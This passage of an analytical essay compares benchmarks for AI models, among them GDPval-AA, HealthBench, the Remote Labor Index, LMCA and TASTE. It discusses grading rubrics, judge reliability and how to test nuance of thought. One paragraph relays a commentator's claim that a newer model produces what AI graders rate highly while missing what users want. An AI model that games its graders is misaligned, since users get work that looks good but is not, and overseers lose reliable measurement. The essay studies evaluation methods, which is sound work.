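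Artificial Analysis combines the three results again into a headline score by treating the rubric results as if the models had played matches against each other. The table compares this score with GDPval-AA for six models, using the highest-scoring setting listed for each. The two scales have different fixed points, so only the gaps within a column matter.

| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 | AA-Briefcase v1.1 |
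|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | 1,796 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1,857 | 1,729 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,856 | 1,672 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,838 | 1,811 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,830 | 1,781 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1,809 | 1,685 |

Kimi trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 10 points on GDPval-AA and by 124 on AA-Briefcase, where the margins of error are only about 11 points. Someone choosing a model from GDPval-AA alone would have thought the two about equal. AA-Briefcase projects involve many more files, and the models have no internet access. GDPval's tasks have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. The scores don't show which of these differences matters most.

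### Physicians write the checklist

HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations, relies entirely on rubrics written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and the grader marks it as met or not met. For the hospital question, a rubric might award five points for saying whom to ask about the stairs and deduct eight for recommending an unsafe dose of painkillers.

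*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The median answer had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

A model, GPT-4.1, does the grading. OpenAI compared it with 60,896 physicians' grades of 29,511 answers, using a measure called macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met",

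$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + G + P}$$

where *C* counts the cases in which the grader and the physician both gave that verdict, *G* those in which only the grader did, and *P* those in which only the physician did. Macro-F1 is the average for the two verdicts. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, giving them equal weight makes the measure less sensitive to how common each verdict is. If physicians marked 80% of criteria as met, a grader that marked everything as met would have 80% raw agreement but a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

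GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample of 3,000, so the figure seems reliable. But the check covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In the AI Overviews study, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Some of these may be easier to grade, such as whether an answer mentions a particular drug, but the published figure doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 grades them.

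A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, even if the extra material makes it harder to use, so Artificial Analysis adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. Points for many small merits can also outweigh one serious fault. In the legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, a document therefore scores zero if it contains a material invented fact, however many criteria it meets. Harvey's studies had found that such inventions largely decided which of two otherwise thorough answers experts preferred.

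The rule for combining criteria into a score can change the result as much as the criteria themselves. GDP.pdf, a test with questions about long professional documents, has about 13 criteria per question, and its headline figure counts only answers that meet them all. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about half the questions. Such a strict rule is better suited to a medication plan, where one error can do harm, than to a list of helpful suggestions.

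### Would a client accept the work?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried grading freelance projects with rubrics but stopped because work could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They now have people decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

The index has 240 projects, mostly past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers. They cover fields including animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether the AI's work is at least as good and would be acceptable to a client. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

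Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept an AI agent's work, but this is weak evidence that they can recognise good work. They accepted the work of the best agent at the time on only 2.5% of projects. If each evaluator had accepted a random 3% of the work, they would still have agreed 94% of the time, nearly always by both rejecting it. When evaluators compared two agents' work and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They also spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each acceptance decision, and they were imagining a client's view rather than paying for the work themselves.

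Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, gives results for three models that also appeared in the June launch of GDPval-AA's panel version. The middle column shows how often each model would beat a human professional, as implied by its Elo score.

| Model | Implied win rate over professionals, GDPval-AA | Automation rate, Remote Labor Index |
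|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 6.3% |

The two tests rank the AI models in the same order but give very different impressions of how useful the models are, partly because freelance projects often involve 3D models and video.

The Center for AI Safety also tested a model as a replacement for the human evaluators. This judge opened the files in real applications, and the researchers set its pass mark so that its pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as the human evaluators did. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. A pass mark that works for older models can therefore be far too lenient for newer ones, even when the judge ranks models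 well.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to notice the problem. GDPval-AA's judges see submitted documents only as extracted text and images, so they may miss similar faults.

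### Choices that change the result

Test designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to hand over all at once. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to accompany real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. People asking for advice often leave out context too. A good adviser might respond to the hospital question by asking whether the mother can climb stairs at all, but neither test lets the model talk with the client.

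Reasoning effort can matter more than the choice of model. On GDPval-AA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,838 at its highest effort setting and 1,742 at the next one down. That is a gap of 96 points, while the top six entries were within 36 points of each other. Instructions and tools also affect results. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them raised its win rate on GDPval by five points.

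A spending limit can favour one model too. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more. With the same limit for all, Fable 5 would have stopped early on more projects. Both rules are reasonable, but the higher limit is better for measuring what a model can do, while an equal limit measures what a customer gets for a fixed sum. On the Intelligence Index in June, GPT-5.5 scored one point below Claude Opus 4.8 but cost $0.99 per task instead of $1.78, and many customers would prefer it for that reason.

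An unusable answer can win a comparison if the other model's answer is worse. Testing whether each answer is acceptable avoids this problem but can't rank two answers that both pass. The Remote Labor Index therefore has a second score, for which evaluators judge which of two agents came closer to acceptable work, and compare overall quality only if both succeeded. For the hospital question, a researcher could include an unlabelled plan by an experienced discharge nurse, and ask other nurses which plan is best and which ones they would let a family follow.

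## Comparing models on nuance of thought

No later event can settle the diary question, so raters have to judge the thinking in an answer from the text alone. This is easier if they look for particular qualities instead of "nuance" in general.

| Part of nuance | What a rater can ask |
|---|---|
| Finding the consideration that decides the question | If this point were false, would the conclusion change? |
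| Stating the strongest opposing view | Would someone who holds that view recognise it as their reason? |
| Fitting confidence to the evidence | Is the answer as sure, or as unsure, as its reasons allow? |
| Drawing distinctions that change the conclusion | Does the advice differ on the two sides of the distinction? |
| Leaving out what doesn't matter | Could this sentence go without weakening the answer? |

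### A balanced answer that misses the issue

Suppose the diary question contains one more fact: "My father has died and left a private diary. On his last day he asked me to burn it unread, and I promised. Would it be wrong of me to read it?" Both answers below are invented.

Model X calls this a deeply personal decision and lists six considerations: the father's privacy, the comfort of hearing his voice again, the risk of painful discoveries, the feelings of relatives, the value of family history, and the promise. For each, it gives one sentence in favour of reading the diary and one against. It concludes that there is no right or wrong answer and suggests talking to a counsellor.

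According to Model Y's answer, the promise changes the question. People disagree about whether the dead have a right to privacy, but here someone gave their word to a man who can no longer release them from it. The best case for reading the diary, in this answer, is that people say things to comfort the dying, and that such a promise may bind less than an ordinary one. The answer then distinguishes curiosity from need. If the diary might name an inherited illness, a friend could look for that and nothing else. Otherwise the answer favors burning the diary, with the caveat that a reasonable person might not.

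X's answer includes more considerations, so a rubric with one point per relevant consideration would favour it. But it gives the promise no more weight than family history. A researcher could show this by deleting the promise from the question and asking again. X's answer could stay almost the same, but Y's would have to change. Even readers who disagree with Y's conclusion can see that its answer identifies the main issue.

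### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same observation. It studies "conceptual questions", which have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. For example, people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still often agree that a particular objection to it is serious or misses the point.

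The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset contains short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. The first version had 951 critiques on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. A model takes the test by rating the same critiques, so LMCA measures how well it recognises good thinking, as a judge of nuance must, rather than how well it thinks for itself.

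The two most important ratings are centrality and strength, both from 0 to 1. Centrality is the share of the position that would be refuted if the claims under attack were false. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z from 75% to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength is how much the critique refutes the claims it attacks. If it halves the reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes, here about 0.17.

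The experts also rate correctness, clarity, focus on a single issue, and "dead weight", meaning text that adds nothing to the argument. The rubric's example of dead weight is complaining that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue" without explaining which complexities or why they matter. For the overall rating, the rater multiplies strength by centrality, then adjusts the result for insight, clarity and errors. A critic's tone, however confident, doesn't affect the strength rating, but overclaiming can lower the correctness rating.

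One position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

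Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique a score of 0.9 and praised its insight. The model had learned the standard reply to such arguments, that a moral claim must be hidden in the premises, but it missed that the critique had pointed to the wrong premise. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Prompts with worked examples prevented some of these failures but not all.

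### How closely models match the experts

Cooper and colleagues compared models by how often they ranked pairs of critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake in proportion to the gap between the expert's two ratings. Confusing a devastating critique with a useless one therefore added much more to a model's error than reversing two similar ones. GPT-5, the best model in 2025, had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Several small models did no better than random.

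Two human raters, Cooper and Oesterheld, agreed with each other more closely than GPT-5 agreed with Cooper. On 209 critiques that both had rated, their ratings differed by an average of 0.139 on a combined measure of all the qualities, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.208.

These results could overstate how well the models judge. Long critiques by the researchers were nearly always strong, and critiques by models were disproportionately weak, so a judge could do well by recognising whether a researcher or a model wrote each one. The experts didn't see the source either, but they could often guess it. Cooper supplied most of the ratings, so the test largely measures agreement with one philosophically trained person.

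The LMCA dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, and models have improved steadily. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests into a single score, 60% of which comes from LMCA. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6 points out of 100. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA part is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are somewhat noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85 on LMCA and 91 on the whole index. Based on the trend so far, the team loosely expects models to approach the LMCA limit in about a year.

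The same material can also test how well models write critiques. A researcher asks one model for a new critique of a position, then asks a second model to rate it, giving the second model the rubric and several expert-rated critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues report that this produces fairly accurate ratings, though the index doesn't yet include them. This seems a more promising way to compare two frontier models on nuance than an unaided verdict, because the judge has examples of what experts consider strong and weak critiques of that position.

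### TASTE and the choice between research proposals

LMCA breaks judgment into parts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests many of those parts together by having the judge decide which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The judge has to weigh whether each proposal picks a question that matters, has a realistic method and avoids repeating earlier work, all before anyone has done the research.

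The researchers, who work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, and the team selected 92 pairs in which the raters clearly preferred one. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with and without the original question. Because the same model wrote all the proposals, a judge's preference for its own writing couldn't easily determine which one it chose.

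Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the experts on 60% of pairs. The other 18 models were within the range that guessing would produce, and the lowest scored about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051, which gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. The true interval is wider, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs. Fable 5 also had the highest score of 19 models, and if 19 judges each tossed a coin for every pair, the highest score would be about 60% on average. Averaging over orders and prompts reduces the effect of luck somewhat, but the 60% score alone is weak evidence that Fable 5 has any skill at this task.

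The effect of reasoning further supports this. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model tested this way improved in both formats. The 17-point human lead also looks real, since its margin of error is about 13 points if the pairs are treated as independent.

Baig and colleagues found an error in the models' judgments that looked systematic rather than random. Both people and models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on fit to the question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were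 only 18 such pairs. The models apparently rewarded a proposal for answering the question, when the experts wanted to know whether the research was worth doing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, makes a related complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to see what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, a model judge would be a poor way to discover the weakness.

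### What the expert labels rest on

Each label in TASTE comes from one researcher, who had to rate the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and report "strong" confidence in both ratings. Before giving final ratings, the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs. The team then compared each researcher's preferences with those of two people outside the discussion. The table shows how often they agreed on proposals written for the same question.

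| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Without any filtering, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but agreement among confident ratings alone rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion may have helped people recognise which of their opinions were well founded, but the rise could be chance, since it is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Also requiring a two-point gap had a larger effect, raising agreement among confident ratings from 68% to 83%, but it left only 18 comparisons.

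The 77% figure is also indirect, because most pairs combine proposals for different questions, often rated by different people. For these pairs, the team drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked whether the proposal the label favoured had the higher score, leaving out ties. Some people score more generously than others, which probably lowers the figure a little.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't match every label. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, the labels and the outside researchers are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. To agree on 77% of pairs, each would have to be right on about 87%, so a judge that was always right would match about 87% of the labels.

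The raters also worked quickly, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in all. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The objection is fair for proposals that depend on earlier research, which a rater might need to look up. In the discussions, 9% of disagreements arose because one researcher didn't know of relevant work.

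Claude Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August but was indistinguishable from guessing on TASTE that month. The tasks differ, since LMCA's critiques include many obviously bad ones and TASTE's proposals all passed several rounds of selection. It may also be harder to predict which research will matter than to see whether an objection works. A single score for "nuance" would hide a large difference between these two kinds of judgment.

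### Ways to build a test of nuance

**Planted flaws.** A researcher can damage one part of a good answer and check whether the judge prefers the original. For example, the researcher could remove Model Y's argument for reading the diary, or replace an expression of doubt with a claim of certainty. Because the researcher knows the right verdict in advance, a wrong one shows which part of nuance the judge overlooks. The test works best for faults that fit in a particular sentence. Poor emphasis is harder to plant, and planted faults may be cruder than the ones frontier models produce. Existing collections of annotated errors, such as *FindTheFlaws*, mostly cover fields where people agree on the right answer.

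Deleting the promise from the diary question applies the same idea to the question itself. This tests the models that answer the question rather than the judge.

**Criteria written by experts.** Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) automatically grades long answers to scientific tasks using guidance written by experts. Experts can write good criteria when they know what a good answer must contain, as with the professional rubrics for medicine and law. For the diary question, one criterion might be "Does the answer explain why the promise matters more than the other considerations?" A rubric misses anything the experts didn't list, and it can turn into a list of topics, which would reward model X.

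Some judgments can be checked against what happens later. *TastyBench* (2025) tests whether models can predict which research will prove useful, and it measures usefulness by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. It counts citations in fixed periods, fits a straight line to the counts and ranks papers by the slope. This method needs no expert raters, but papers also gain citations because their authors are famous or their subject is fashionable. Such tests need many questions, because a sound judgment can still turn out badly. Forecasts are a good way to test whether a model's confidence fits the evidence, since about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely should happen.

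One part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, if the model gives a probability for A, and a separate copy gives one for "A and B", the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. Cooper and colleagues approved 567 such checks by hand. The method works on questions where nobody knows the truth, and a failure shows that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. But a model can pass the checks with answers that are shallow or wrong.

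**Persuasion.** Older datasets often recorded which argument people found convincing. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes two of them. *UKPConvArg1* has 11,650 pairs of short arguments with verdicts from crowd workers, and *Winning Arguments* has 8,526 forum replies, labelled by whether the person addressed said the reply had changed their mind. *DebateBench* has much longer texts: transcripts of competitive debates, with the judges' ratings of each speech. These verdicts and ratings don't directly measure nuance, because a one-sided speech can persuade people better than an answer that states the other side fairly. Cooper and colleagues mention a collection of essays with expert ratings, but those ratings mainly assess the writer's command of English.

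LMCA rates each quality separately, which lets a reader see that one model finds the central issue while another writes more clearly. This works only if the qualities can be separated in practice. Cooper and colleagues often couldn't agree whether a critique was a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. For example, a critique showing that a voting system violates an unimportant rule has either fully proved a small point or barely damaged a large one, depending on how the reader understands its aim. The team therefore uses only the product of strength and centrality when scoring models. Feuer and colleagues found that a judge may also give every quality nearly the same score, in which case the separate ratings provide little more information than a single rating would.

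A comparison of two frontier models could combine several of these methods. Planting flaws in some answers would test whether the judge notices them. Rival models could check the answers for factual errors first, and the judge could then rate each part of nuance separately, using expert-rated examples on the same question. For the diary question, experts would have to write and rate those examples. This is expensive, but a few dozen questions prepared this way would be more informative than thousands of verdicts made without such preparation.

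### Whether nuance is a matter of taste

Some readers admire an answer that dwells on the father's wishes, and others find it sentimental. If judging nuance is only a matter of taste, a test of nuance measures only whether a model shares the raters' preferences. The low agreement among TASTE's researchers, who do similar work in the same field, seems to support this view. So does one of LMCA's examples, in which the position text argues that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom because only interference by others can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and says it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four experts gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They still disagreed after discussing it, because the argument depends on how a reader reacts to the comparison.

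But much disagreement has other causes. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and used a model to classify the reasons for disagreement.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
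| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the disagreements that come from different weights are clearly a matter of taste. Misreadings, missing knowledge and confusing text account for 32% of the disagreements, and more time or better writing could remove many of those. Disagreements that come from different expectations are about facts, so someone could in principle find out who was right. The shares are rough, since a model assigned the categories and nearly a fifth of the disagreements fit none of them.

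LMCA's experts also agreed much more closely when they had time. Four to six of them rated 52 critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Most of the large differences shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which is hard to explain if they were only reporting which side they liked.

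The reply is limited because these experts work on similar questions and some are close colleagues. They may have a common taste for short, explicit, analytical arguments that a novelist or a priest would not share. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. To support a broader claim, a researcher could recruit raters from several traditions, report their ratings separately, and accept a range of verdicts where they still disagree.

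Such raters would probably disagree about the advice in Y's diary answer. Some would say a promise to a dying man binds absolutely, and others that the living matter more. Both groups could still fault X's answer, because neither would think the promise and the family history deserved equal space.
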